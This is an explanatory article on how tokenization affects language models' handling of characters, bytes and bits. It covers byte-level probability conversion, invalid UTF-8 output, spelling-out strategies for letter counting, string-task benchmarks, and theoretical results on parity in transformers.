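Suppose someone types the letter "a" and asks for the next character. The usual procedure turns the prompt into the token *a* and reads off the second row, which gives "b" a probability of 2%. But a text that starts with "a" could also start with the token *ab*, which is more likely. The correct calculation adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that cover the text so far. A sequence covers the text if it reaches the end of the text and only its last token extends further, if any does.

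| Text starts with | Covering sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | *a*; *ab* | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.900 |
| ab | *ab*; *a*, *b* | 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.606 |
| aa | *a*, *a*; *a*, *ab* | 0.30 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.294 |

The probability that "b" comes next is 0.606 / 0.900, or 67%, and the probability of "a" is 33%. In general, with C(s) for the sequences that cover a text s, and sc for s followed by the character c,

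$$P(s) = \sum_{(t_1,\dots,t_n)\,\in\,C(s)} p(t_1,\dots,t_n), \qquad P(c \mid s) = \frac{P(sc)}{P(s)}$$

The same formula works for bytes. If the prompt is "b", only the token *b* covers it, so the usual procedure gives the right answer. The error arises when a prompt ends partway through a token that the text would otherwise have contained.

This happens with real models too. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the text "natural language processin" to a small Llama model, which assigned the token *g* a probability of 0.002. English speakers rarely end a prompt mid-word, but they sometimes end one with a space, which has the same effect because most tokens for words begin with a space. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives "one" a probability of 0.98. Vieira and colleagues found that adding a space to the end of the prompt reduces this to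 5 × 10⁻⁷.

In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. For punctuation in code, the figure is above 50% with six of the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined. They asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off at a boundary inside a token. Accuracy on this trivial task fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better.

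### Adding up the sequences

This is difficult because the number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text. GPT-2 has 36,608 of them for "Hello, worl". But the model assigns nearly all of them a very low probability, and the one that ends in the token for "world" accounts for about 98% of the total.

Vieira and colleagues give an exact algorithm that lists every token sequence and a faster one that keeps only the K most probable at each step. The faster one treats sequences as the same if they differ only in how an unfinished last token ends. With Llama-3.1-8B, it processed 36 bytes per second at K = 2, 27 at K = 8 and 3 at K = 128. Its next-byte probabilities were almost identical at K = 8 and K = 128.

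They also report that adding up the probabilities of many token sequences improves the model's predictions. On the first 4,000 bytes of a set of Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.1-8B needed 0.53 bits per byte with this method and 0.66 when they counted only the tokenizer's own split. They attribute the gain to the probability the model gives to other splits.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, found no such gain. Their method, ByteSampler, leaves out every sequence the tokenizer would never produce, such as *a*, *b* in the example above. On 10,000 extracts, it predicted bytes exactly as well as Vieira and colleagues' method, which includes those sequences. The larger sample suggests that unusual splits add little for ordinary text, and that the improvement on Wikipedia depends on something specific to that test.

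Leaving out those sequences greatly reduces the compute needed for exact calculation. ByteSampler can tell whether a tokenizer could have produced a sequence by checking only each pair of neighbouring tokens. Almost all of the text then has just one possible split, with alternatives only near the end. For random 100-character extracts, listing every covering sequence would mean running about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens through the model. ByteSampler needed 24.2 tokens on average, compared with 23.5 for ordinary tokenization.

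Hayase and colleagues then cut texts off at random characters and had small models predict the character that came next. They compared ByteSampler with a common shortcut called token healing, which deletes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate a new one that starts with the deleted text.

| Method | English, OLMo2-1B | Chinese, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenization | 29.5% | 32.8% |
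| Token healing | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

The conversion itself barely affects quality. In English, the original token model needed 0.85 bits per character and the converted one 0.87. In Chinese, the figures were 3.50 and 3.43.

The method's speed depends on how the program uses it. The program can correct the end of the prompt once, by drawing one of the covering sequences at random in proportion to its probability, and then generate tokens as usual. In the toy example, it would start with *ab* two times out of three. With Llama-3.1-8B, this was as fast as normal generation, at about 183 bytes per second. Generating every byte separately was about five times slower, at 37 bytes per second, as expected when a token averages five bytes and the network has to run once per byte.

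Byte probabilities can also be used to combine models with different vocabularies. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) used an earlier exact method to do this. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small models from different developers, and the combination beat the best of the three on five of seven benchmarks.

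### Bytes outside, tokens inside

A program that uses ByteSampler can treat the model as if it read and wrote single bytes, but the network has the same weights and embeddings and still receives tokens. If the program generates "strawberry" one byte at a time, it keeps regrouping the bytes into the tokens that the tokenizer would have used, and the network runs on those. An r generated as a separate byte therefore becomes part of a larger token.

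This procedure gets its spelling from the tokenizer's table, which lists the bytes of every token. To find the probability that the next character is an r, the program adds the probabilities of the tokens that continue with an r. This works even if the network hasn't learned which tokens contain an r, so there is no reason to expect the conversion to help a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry". Hayase and colleagues caution that a converted model may lack the benefits of training on bytes. Changing the units the network itself processes requires retraining it on byte tokens.

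### Output that is not valid text

Token models can produce single bytes without any conversion, and these bytes sometimes don't form characters. For example, GPT-4 writes 誕 as two tokens, and the first covers only two of its three bytes. The third byte must start with 10. If the model followed the first token with *str*, the next byte would be 01110011, the letter s, and the result would not be valid text. Most programs show a question mark in a black diamond in place of the broken part.

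Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that a model can output invalid UTF-8 if its vocabulary has a token that isn't valid UTF-8 by itself, since the model could output just that token. They also explain a related bug in several programs that serve language models. These programs converted each token to text as soon as it arrived, so they showed replacement symbols for 誕 even when the second token correctly completed it. Waiting for the rest of the character avoids this.

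How often a model breaks the rule depends on what it has learned. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, trained a model with 355 million parameters on Chinese, Japanese, Korean and some English. They gave it a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens so that it had to write many characters byte by byte. In Chinese, 56% of its training tokens were single bytes. They then prompted it with only the first two bytes of a character and checked whether its continuation was valid.

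The model's general predictions stopped improving much after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but validity didn't level off until 4.2 billion. But when the characters came in the middle of a sentence, validity levelled off before the general predictions did. So the delay mainly affects bytes without context, which are rare in practice.

Final validity was about 96% for common characters on a scale that gives partial credit for unfinished characters. It was 50% by a strict standard, which counts an output as invalid even if its only fault is that it stops in the middle of a character.

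The UTF-8 rule concerns the first bits of each byte. The network doesn't receive those bits, so it has to learn from examples which byte tokens can follow which. It learned this well for three-byte characters. It did about as well on characters that had never appeared in its training text as on those that had, so it had learned more than a list of characters. But when given the first byte of a four-byte character, it produced the same emoji, two pink hearts, in all 43 trials. According to Moon and colleagues, this was the only four-byte character it had seen in training. A program that could read the bits would apply the same rule to both lengths.

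Moon and colleagues ran the same tests on ten open models. Qwen-3.5 9B produced valid output most often, 89.8% of the time by the strict standard, but when a sentence called for a particular character and supplied its first bytes, it completed the right character only 0.5% of the time. Their own small model did so 47.8% of the time. They suggest that a small vocabulary gives a model more practice with bytes. The test may also put models with large vocabularies at a disadvantage. If a character normally has its own token, a prompt that contains only its first bytes ends partway through that token, and the model has learned that the rest of the character doesn't follow. In ordinary use, such a model would rarely write the character in bytes.

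Developers can rule out invalid output completely with a simple program that tracks how many more bytes the current character needs and blocks every token that would make it invalid. This guarantees valid text but not the right character. The small model still chose the wrong character in about 40% of cases when it had a sentence as context.

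## Writing the letters out before answering

A token model can receive a word's individual letters if it first spells the word out, because whatever it writes becomes part of its input. If it starts its answer with "s t r a w b e r r y", later forward passes receive each of the ten letters as its own token, usually together with the space before it. This has much the same effect as using a program to override the tokenizer and pass in single characters.

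Models used to write out a word's letters mainly when a prompt told them to work step by step. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and these models often spell words out without being asked.

### The procedure on one word

Suppose a model with GPT-4o's tokenizer receives "strawberry" as the single token 101830. It first writes the letters, then goes through them while keeping a count of the r's:

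| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With xᵢ for the letter at position i and cᵢ for the count after it, each step is

$$c_i = c_{i-1} + [x_i = \text{r}], \qquad c_0 = 0$$

where the bracket is 1 if the letter is an r and 0 otherwise. The network only has to find the next letter, compare it with r and add at most 1 to a number it has just written. A longer word takes more steps, but each step is as easy as before.

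The method works only if the model recalls the spelling correctly, copies every letter once and in order, and keeps the count right. A spelling mistake is the hardest of these errors to notice afterwards. A model that writes "s t r a w b e r y" can count the r's in it correctly and still answer 2 instead of 3.

Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, all n steps succeed with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps all succeed only about 37% of the time.

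### Recalling the spelling

Hiraoka and Inui tested the first step, spelling, separately. They gave four models a few examples such as "hello : h e l l o", then asked them to spell a new token with at least five lowercase letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of its tokens without a mistake, but Amber-6.7B spelled only 59%. The researchers left out smaller models, of around three billion parameters, because these spelled too badly in early trials.

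All four models were right more than 94% of the time on the first letter and less often on later ones. Long tokens were about as easy as short ones, which suggests that a model can spell some tokens and not others. If it instead made errors at a steady rate per letter, it would fail much more often on a 14-letter token than on a five-letter one.

Writing the letters one at a time also makes recall easier. After "s t r a w", the network has to produce only the next letter, and the letters so far narrow down the options. Hiraoka and Inui found signs that LLaMA3-8B uses this context. When they switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for the first or second letter, accuracy fell only a little. Switching off those for later letters lowered it more. The network also draws on the original token as well as the letters so far. In three of the four models, attention to that token peaked at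 the same layer where probes suddenly became much better at reading the next letter.

They conclude that spelling a word out is a task models have to learn in its own right, and that a model that can spell a word may still fail to reverse it or insert a letter. They didn't test reversal or insertion. Rabe and colleagues' models failed to reverse words, which fits this conclusion, but those models were small and had to answer directly.

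*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of practical tasks, tested whether models could turn a text into a log of keystrokes and work out the final text from such a log, including its backspaces. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, which answer without long reasoning, wrote the log correctly 86% and 90% of the time, so they could evidently spell, but they never reconstructed the text correctly. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason first, reconstructed it correctly 94% and 100% of the time. A score of exactly zero can come from consistently misreading the instructions, so the true gap in ability may be smaller.

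Hou and colleagues also looked for letter counts inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained a probe to predict how often each character occurred in a string from the model's internal state at the string's last token. The probe's F1 score rose sharply in the first two or three layers, well above the 0.16 of a control trained on shuffled answers. The probe did best on ordinary words and strings of symbols, worse on words with typos and worst on random letters.

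This suggests that a model will have particular trouble giving direct answers about random strings. The trouble may be smaller when the model writes the letters out, because it can spell each token in turn and doesn't need the total for the whole string at the last token.

### What the written steps add

*SUBTOKENTEST* has 1,700 questions in ten tasks, and Hou and colleagues kept the logic simple so that most of the difficulty lies in handling characters. The table shows how often models got the whole answer right on six of the tasks. R1 is DeepSeek's reasoning model, built on the same base model as V3. The two columns for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, show its results with low and high settings for how much it reasons.

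| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode or decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 14% | 38% | 40% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 86% | 98% | 97% |
| Restore text with swapped characters | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% | 91% |
| Mask digits in card and phone numbers | 54% | 96% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Read a map of a Sokoban puzzle | 79% | 99% | 74% | 89% | 98% |
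| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% | 94% |

The comparison within o4-mini is the most informative, because only the amount of reasoning changes. On Gomoku boards drawn with typed characters, more reasoning raised accuracy on diagonals from 42% to 97%. The average response for the Gomoku task grew from 2,069 tokens to 13,037. Some of the gain may come from double-checking rather than from separating the characters, but R1 does split rows into single characters in its written reasoning on these boards.

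The cipher results show how errors add up. R1's answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 43% were entirely correct.

More writing doesn't always help. R1 correctly aligned the columns in 24% of the tables it was asked to lay out and V3 in 41%, although R1 used 36 times as many tokens. On one Gomoku board, R1 used more than 12,000 tokens going over a single row again and again. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs did worse on most tasks than a similar Qwen model without that training.

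Hou and colleagues then varied the length of that small model's reasoning on the biological sequences. If it stopped early, they inserted a word such as "Wait" to make it continue, and if it went on too long, they cut it off. Its answers improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse. They call the decline overthinking, but forcing a model to go on after it has finished may cause mistakes. The model was also very poor at the task to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

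Written steps seem to help most when the items to count are already in the prompt. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, R1 scored 94.6% and V3 63.1% at counting how often a given item occurs in a text. R1's lead was much smaller, 75.0% to 71.3%, at counting the parts inside a word or character. For that task, a model has to recall the letters of an English word, the components of a Chinese character or the letters of a Korean syllable, and writing them out doesn't correct any it recalls wrongly.

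The same researchers tested five models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. With the prompt, the average score of OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 24.6% to 37.3%, while the score of Doubao-lite, a weaker model, rose only from 16.3% to 16.4%.

### Current models on string tasks

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. The exam has no category for counting letters. The closest are 24 questions about reordering, reversing or editing strings and 32 about manipulating symbols by fixed rules. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run a program to get the answer.

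Each question on the exam comes in four versions, and the main score estimates how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased this score by an average of 26.0 percentage points on the string questions and 26.2 on the symbol questions. The increase was only 1.9 points for counting objects in pictures, which again suggests that written steps can't make up for information the model fails to take in.

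Kelly and colleagues report individual models' scores only for a wider group of 160 questions, which also covers arithmetic, sorting and strict formatting instructions. The token counts in the table are average reasoning tokens over the whole exam, and companies count these tokens differently.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, less effort | Score | Reasoning tokens, more effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
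| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 | 57.2% | 204 | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 | 55.1% | 6,616 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 | 95.8% | 9,852 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 47.8% | 1,838 | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 | 77.7% | 2,951 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 2.2% | 3,473 | 69.6% |

The low scores understate how often the models get a single answer right. If errors were spread evenly, a model that got 96% of single answers right would get all 16 right only about 52% of the time. So the best models are usually correct even with little reasoning, and more reasoning makes them correct almost every time. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash depends on reasoning much more than they do.

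The count of reasoning tokens covers only the separate reasoning before the reply, so a model with a count of zero may still have written letters or steps in the reply itself instead of answering in a single forward pass. These results therefore can't show how well current models handle characters without writing anything out.

A model can do the work correctly and still give the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, nearly all of them from the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model derived the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Three of the four people who listed the capital letters in a sentence also made a mistake, either leaving one out or adding one.

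Some models still struggle with string tasks. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, list string manipulation among the tasks that people find almost trivial but models fail. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found large differences among open models on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b beat the larger Qwen3.6-27B by 59 percentage points on this task, but by only 11 on recognizing palindromes. Edit distance requires many more intermediate results, so a model that doesn't keep track of them reliably has more chances to fail.

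### Training on letters and positions

Developers can also train a model directly on the spelling of its tokens. *Enhancing Character-Level Understanding in LLMs through Token Internal Structure Learning* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TIPA, which turns the tokenizer's vocabulary into exercises. For the token *girl*, the model has to write that character 4 is l, 3 is r, 2 is i and 1 is g. Because the list runs backwards, its first number is the token's length, which the model has to determine before it writes anything.

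The first test of TIPA was correcting Chinese spelling, where the model had to give the position of each wrong character. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at matching characters to positions from 4.0% to 79.5%. Adding TIPA brought it to 84.7%, and adding similar exercises on whole sentences brought it to 87.5%. The share of sentences with every correction right rose less, from 69.6% to 72.4%.

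A second experiment is more useful for judging transfer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues mixed exercises for the whole vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B into a general set of training conversations. They tested the model on three kinds of question that weren't in the exercises, and compared it with a model trained on the conversations alone. The scores are averages over eight test sets in seven languages.

| Question | Conversations only | With TIPA |
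|---|---|---|
| How often a character occurs | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| How many characters a text has | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| How many different characters it has | 9.3% | 18.7% |

The exercises helped with all three, and the model's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed the same. But the gains are small given that the exercises covered the letters, their order and the length of nearly every token. A model that had learned all this and could use it freely should score much higher than 38.6% on counting. Either it didn't remember the exercises well, or it could recite the spellings in the format it had practised but didn't use them to answer other questions.

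*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model only to count r's would also help it count other letters. On a test of 7,790 words, the fine-tuned model made fewer mistakes with a's and m's as well as r's. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was learning, to some extent, to count letters in general. But some of the improvement could have come from the model learning to give higher numbers, which would help with every letter if it had always guessed too low.

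Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on new examples of the task types in their benchmark, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. Its average score rose from 11.7% to 20.4%. Its accuracy at counting an item in a text doubled to 49.9%, but it got no better at reordering items so that none kept its old neighbours, where it scored 0.2%, or at restoring characters that had been replaced with lookalikes. The experiment didn't test whether the training helped with tasks outside the benchmark.

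### Telling a general skill from a routine

A higher score on familiar words could mean the model has learned to process letters, or only that it has memorized more words and a format for answering. These explanations predict different results when the questions change.

| Change to the test | If the model has a general skill | If it has a narrow routine |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a letter it never practised on | Accuracy stays about the same | Only the practised letters improve |
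| Use longer words than in training | Accuracy falls gradually, roughly as qⁿ | Accuracy collapses soon after the longest training words |
| Use invented words | It spells them from the tokens they contain | It drifts towards real words |
| Split the same word into other tokens | It gives the same answer | The answer depends on the split |
| Change one letter in the spelling it wrote | The count changes to match | It still gives the count for the original word |

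The last of these tests checks whether the model uses the letters it has written to get its answer. If a researcher changes the model's own "s t r a w b e r r y" to "s t r a w b e x r y" and lets it continue, a model that counts the r's in the spelling should answer 2. One that answers 3 may have recalled the number without using the spelling. A model that notices and corrects the error would also answer 3, so the researcher would have to read what it writes next to tell the two apart.

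Invented words are useful tests because the model can't have memorized their letter counts. If a made-up word splits into familiar tokens, such as *berry* and *str*, the model only needs to join two spellings it knows. Words made of tokens that rarely occur in training text are harder, since the model may never have learned to spell those tokens.

OpenAI's o3 scored 86.7% on the English part of Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, but 69.1% on the Chinese part and 67.8% on the Korean. Native speakers scored about 88% in Chinese and 92% in Korean, so harder questions don't explain most of the gap. But the tasks in the three languages aren't exact equivalents, because splitting a Chinese text into characters doesn't show the components within each character the way splitting an English word shows its letters.

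The questions also have to rule out easy guesses. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) includes two counting tasks with examples chosen so that shortcuts based on the word alone don't help predict the answer. Without this control, a model could do well just by learning that longer words contain more different letters.

Researchers can test the same model with and without written steps. If training improves only the answers with written steps, the model has learned a procedure. If direct answers improve too, training has probably changed what the network can retrieve or compute in a single pass. People who say that a model "can count letters" often don't specify whether it needs to write out the steps.

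### A legitimate method or a workaround

Writing letters out can be seen as an ordinary way to process them, just as doing long multiplication on paper still counts as multiplying. The letters a model writes become separate inputs to its later passes, and the network computes on them. The method applies to words of any length, and a reader can check the written spelling. The extra tokens it requires are a weaker objection than they were in 2025, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed an average of only 204 reasoning tokens per question at high effort.

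Unlike a token model, a person who multiplies on paper can see the digits of the original problem and check them again. A model that has written "s t r a w b e r y" can return to token 101830, but that token doesn't show the missing r, so the model has to recall the spelling again from the same knowledge that produced the mistake. In this respect, the method is a workaround for missing input. The model receives the letters as input only after it has written them, along with any spelling mistakes.

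This matters little for common words, which strong models spell very reliably. It matters more for passwords, serial numbers and misspelled names, where the exact characters are important and the model may never have seen the string. A model with tools can avoid the problem by copying the string into a short program that counts its characters. It can copy whole tokens without knowing how to spell them, because the tokenizer's table converts them into the exact letters before the program runs.

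## Computing on bits, hashes and encoded data

Once a model has written out the characters of a password, it can count or compare them. Tasks involving bits usually require more, such as combining strings of bits, checking them for errors or packing them into fewer bytes. A model can fail at these tasks because it misreads the bits or because it can't carry out the operation, and the wrong answer may look the same in both cases.

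### One operation in two notations

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Programs apply it to whole bytes one position at a time, for example to encrypt data. With x and y for the inputs and z for the result, each position i follows the rule

$$z_i = x_i \oplus y_i = (x_i + y_i) \bmod 2$$

where "mod 2" keeps the remainder after division by 2, so 1 + 1 gives 0.

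The table shows the XOR of 178 and 108. Hexadecimal notation has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and A to F, and each one stands for four bits. The last column shows how GPT-4's tokenizer splits the binary digits, in threes from the left.

| | Binary | Hexadecimal | Tokens for the binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First byte (178) | 10110010 | B2 | 101, 100, 10 |
| Second byte (108) | 01101100 | 6C | 011, 011, 00 |
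| XOR (222) | 11011110 | DE | 110, 111, 10 |

A person can XOR two binary numbers using only the rule for single bits. GPT-4 receives the bits here in groups, so it has to map the tokens 101 and 011 to 110, because they differ in their first two digits. It could learn this as a table of 80 pairs, 64 for the eight three-digit tokens and 16 for the two-digit tokens at the end. That is far less to learn than the spelling of a whole vocabulary.

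The table works only if the token boundaries line up. If someone leaves out the leading zero of the second byte, its tokens become 110, 110 and 0, and the model has to split them to pair the right digits.

Each hexadecimal digit represents exactly four bits but doesn't show them. The tokenizer separates letters from digits, so B2 becomes B and 2, and nothing about the letter B indicates the bits 1011. To compute B2 XOR 6C, the model must have either learned the bits for each digit or memorized results such as B XOR 6 = D. A full table of such pairs has 256 entries. The answer, DE, adds a small complication because it consists only of letters and may be a single token.

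Changing the notation helps to find the cause of a mistake. If a model solves an XOR problem correctly when the bits are separated by spaces but not when they are written in hexadecimal, it can perform XOR but has trouble recovering the bits from the hexadecimal digits.

### Parity depends on every bit

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. It equals the XOR of all the bits:

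$$p = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$$

The byte 10110010 has four 1s, so its parity is 0. If the last bit changes, the byte has five 1s and its parity is 1. The same flip changes only the last digit of the byte's XOR with 01101100.

Each digit of an XOR depends on two input bits, while parity depends on all of them. An estimate of the number of 1s is also not enough for parity, because a count that is off by one always gives the wrong answer. When Haiku tracks the length of a line, by contrast, an error of a few characters often does no harm.

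Grouping digits into tokens adds little to this difficulty. The tokens 101, 100 and 10 have parities 0, 1 and 1, and their XOR is 0, the parity of the whole byte. This works for the same reason that letter counts add up across tokens. Only 14 tokens consist of one to three binary digits, so a model needs to know only 14 parities to find the parity of any string of bits, though it still has to combine the parities of the tokens in that string.

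Written steps make the combining easy. The model writes the parity of the bits so far and updates it at each new bit:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each step is the XOR of two bits. Answering directly is harder because the network has to combine all the bits in one forward pass.

### What attention makes difficult

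Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around attention. Theorists have studied parity in transformers since Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). They assume the easiest possible input, in which each bit is its own token.

Hahn first considered a simplified kind of attention, in which each head takes information from only one position. For any such network, one can set some input bits to values that make the heads attend to those bits. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Changing any of the other remaining bits changes the parity but not the output, so the network must get some strings wrong.

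Real attention heads average over many positions, so every bit can have some influence, but in an evenly weighted average of n bits each one contributes only 1/n. Hahn proved that the effect on the output of flipping one bit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, assuming a limit on how much the network's other operations can amplify a change. A network could still give the right answer every time, but on long strings it would assign that answer only slightly more probability than the wrong one.

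Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, designed such a network by hand, with two layers. It works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the length of the string plus one for a start marker.
2. Each position compares its own number with k, and only position k sets a flag.
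3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones.
4. The network subtracts the second head's output from the first's. The result is positive if the flag is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

For 10110010, k is 4, so the flag is at position 4 and the answer is "even". When n is even, the final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

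where c sets how strongly the heads prefer their own positions, and tanh c is always below 1. The network turns the score into a probability of "odd", with a score of zero giving 50%. For seven bits, the right answer therefore gets a probability of at most 50.8%, and for 99 bits at most 50.005%.

The network made no mistakes in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Chiang and Cholak also show that layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales vectors, can make the network's confidence arbitrarily high. This holds only for an idealized version of the operation, because practical software adds a small constant that limits the rescaling.

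Yet when they trained networks of the same size from random starting weights, none learned parity, whatever settings they tried. Their own design suggests why. It multiplies the count of 1s by a weight that should be exactly 1. If that weight were 1.02, a count of 50 would become 51, and the network would answer "odd" instead of "even". Training improves a network through many small adjustments, which works poorly when a small change in a weight turns right answers into wrong ones.

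### Sensitivity and learning

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that this brittleness isn't specific to one design. They use a measure called average sensitivity. For a string x and a task f, let s(x, f) be the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped. The average over all strings of n bits is

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} s(x, f)$$

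For strings of 100 bits, the values differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | Average sensitivity at 100 bits | Growth with length n |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first bit | 1 | constant |
| Decide whether more than half the bits are 1 | about 8 | like √n |
| Compute the parity | 100 | n |

Hahn and Rofin then consider what happens to a transformer's answers when all its weights change slightly in a random direction. They write the two possible answers as 1 and −1 and measure the average squared change in the output. For very long strings and a sufficiently wide network, they prove that

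$$\text{average squared change} \;\geq\; \frac{as_n(f)}{n} - \text{a small correction}$$

even when the change in the weights is tiny. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. The outputs would change that much if all of them moved to 0, halfway between the two answers. For the other two tasks, the bound approaches zero as the strings get longer, so it doesn't rule out stable solutions.

A transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore fails if its weights change slightly. This helps to explain why training rarely finds such a transformer, and why one trained on short strings tends to fail on longer ones. Hahn and Rofin also point out that recurrent networks, an older type that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, learn parity easily. Their internal state can store the current value from the "parity so far" row. Transformers also lose this sensitivity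 to small weight changes when they can write out intermediate results.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), shows that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity for strings of every length, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow only slightly faster than √n. Chiang and Cholak's design needs only two layers, but it gives every position the length of the whole string, which a model reading from left to right doesn't know in advance. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer design that uses ordinary attention and doesn't need the length. Current language models have dozens of layers, so the main obstacle is learning the weights.

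These theorems concern strings of unlimited length, so they are little help in predicting how a particular model will do on eight or 64 bits. A network could memorize the parities of all 256 possible bytes, for instance. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails even to report the first bit of a string once the strings are long enough. In the paper's experiments, however, trained transformers learned that task reliably at moderate lengths.

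Training on the intermediate results makes parity much easier to learn. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn it this way in a single weight update. Fine-tuning a model to discover a hidden rule from examples of bits is harder because the examples don't include the intermediate results.

### Compressing text by hand

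To compute parity, a model only has to keep track of one bit. Compression algorithms require it to keep track of much more, and some also require it to work with individual bits. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) gave 15 open models the code of four compression algorithms and asked them to work out the results without running the code. The 250 inputs included repeated patterns, log entries and small tables.

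Run-length encoding, the simplest of these compression methods, records *aaab* as three *a*s and one *b*. LZW builds a dictionary of strings it has already encountered and writes each string's number in place of the string. Arithmetic coding turns a whole text into one fraction between 0 and 1. Huffman coding gives frequent characters shorter bit codes.

For the text *abac*, a Huffman coder could use 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c, which turns the text into 010011. The coder then adds two zeros to fill a byte, giving 01001100, or 76 in decimal. To produce the same output, a model has to count the characters, choose the codes, join them, cut the result into bytes and convert each byte to a decimal number. If it drops one bit, every later bit shifts and most of the remaining bytes come out wrong.

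The table shows results for QwQ-32B, the strongest of the models, which writes out its reasoning. Maveli and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every question and counted the question as solved if at least one attempt was right. They also fine-tuned QwQ on worked examples that followed the code step by step.

| Algorithm | Compress | Decompress | Compress, after fine-tuning | Decompress, after fine-tuning |
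|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length encoding | 57.6% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| LZW | 18.0% | 12.6% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Arithmetic coding | 27.6% | 2.3% | 78.6% | 30.8% |
| Huffman coding | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 35.0% |

None of the 15 models compressed any text correctly when given the Huffman compressor's code, and fine-tuning QwQ didn't change that. Decompression is easier because the model receives the table of codes and only has to look them up. The fine-tuned scores are rough, since they appear to come from very small test sets. A score of 30.77%, for example, would result from 4 right answers out of 13.

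Arithmetic coding initially shows the largest gap between compression and decompression. Maveli and colleagues attribute it to the delicate calculations with fractions that decompression requires. Their scoring may also have contributed. They accepted a compressed fraction within about 0.001 of the right one, and the first few characters of a text largely determine the fraction's first three decimal places. A model could therefore make mistakes later in the text and still pass the compression test, but decompression required every character to be right.

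They conclude that tokenization is not the bottleneck. Models from both the Llama and Qwen families did badly, even though Llama's tokenizer groups about three binary digits into a token and Qwen's works differently. QwQ also did about twice as well at arithmetic coding as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same tokenizer and number of parameters.

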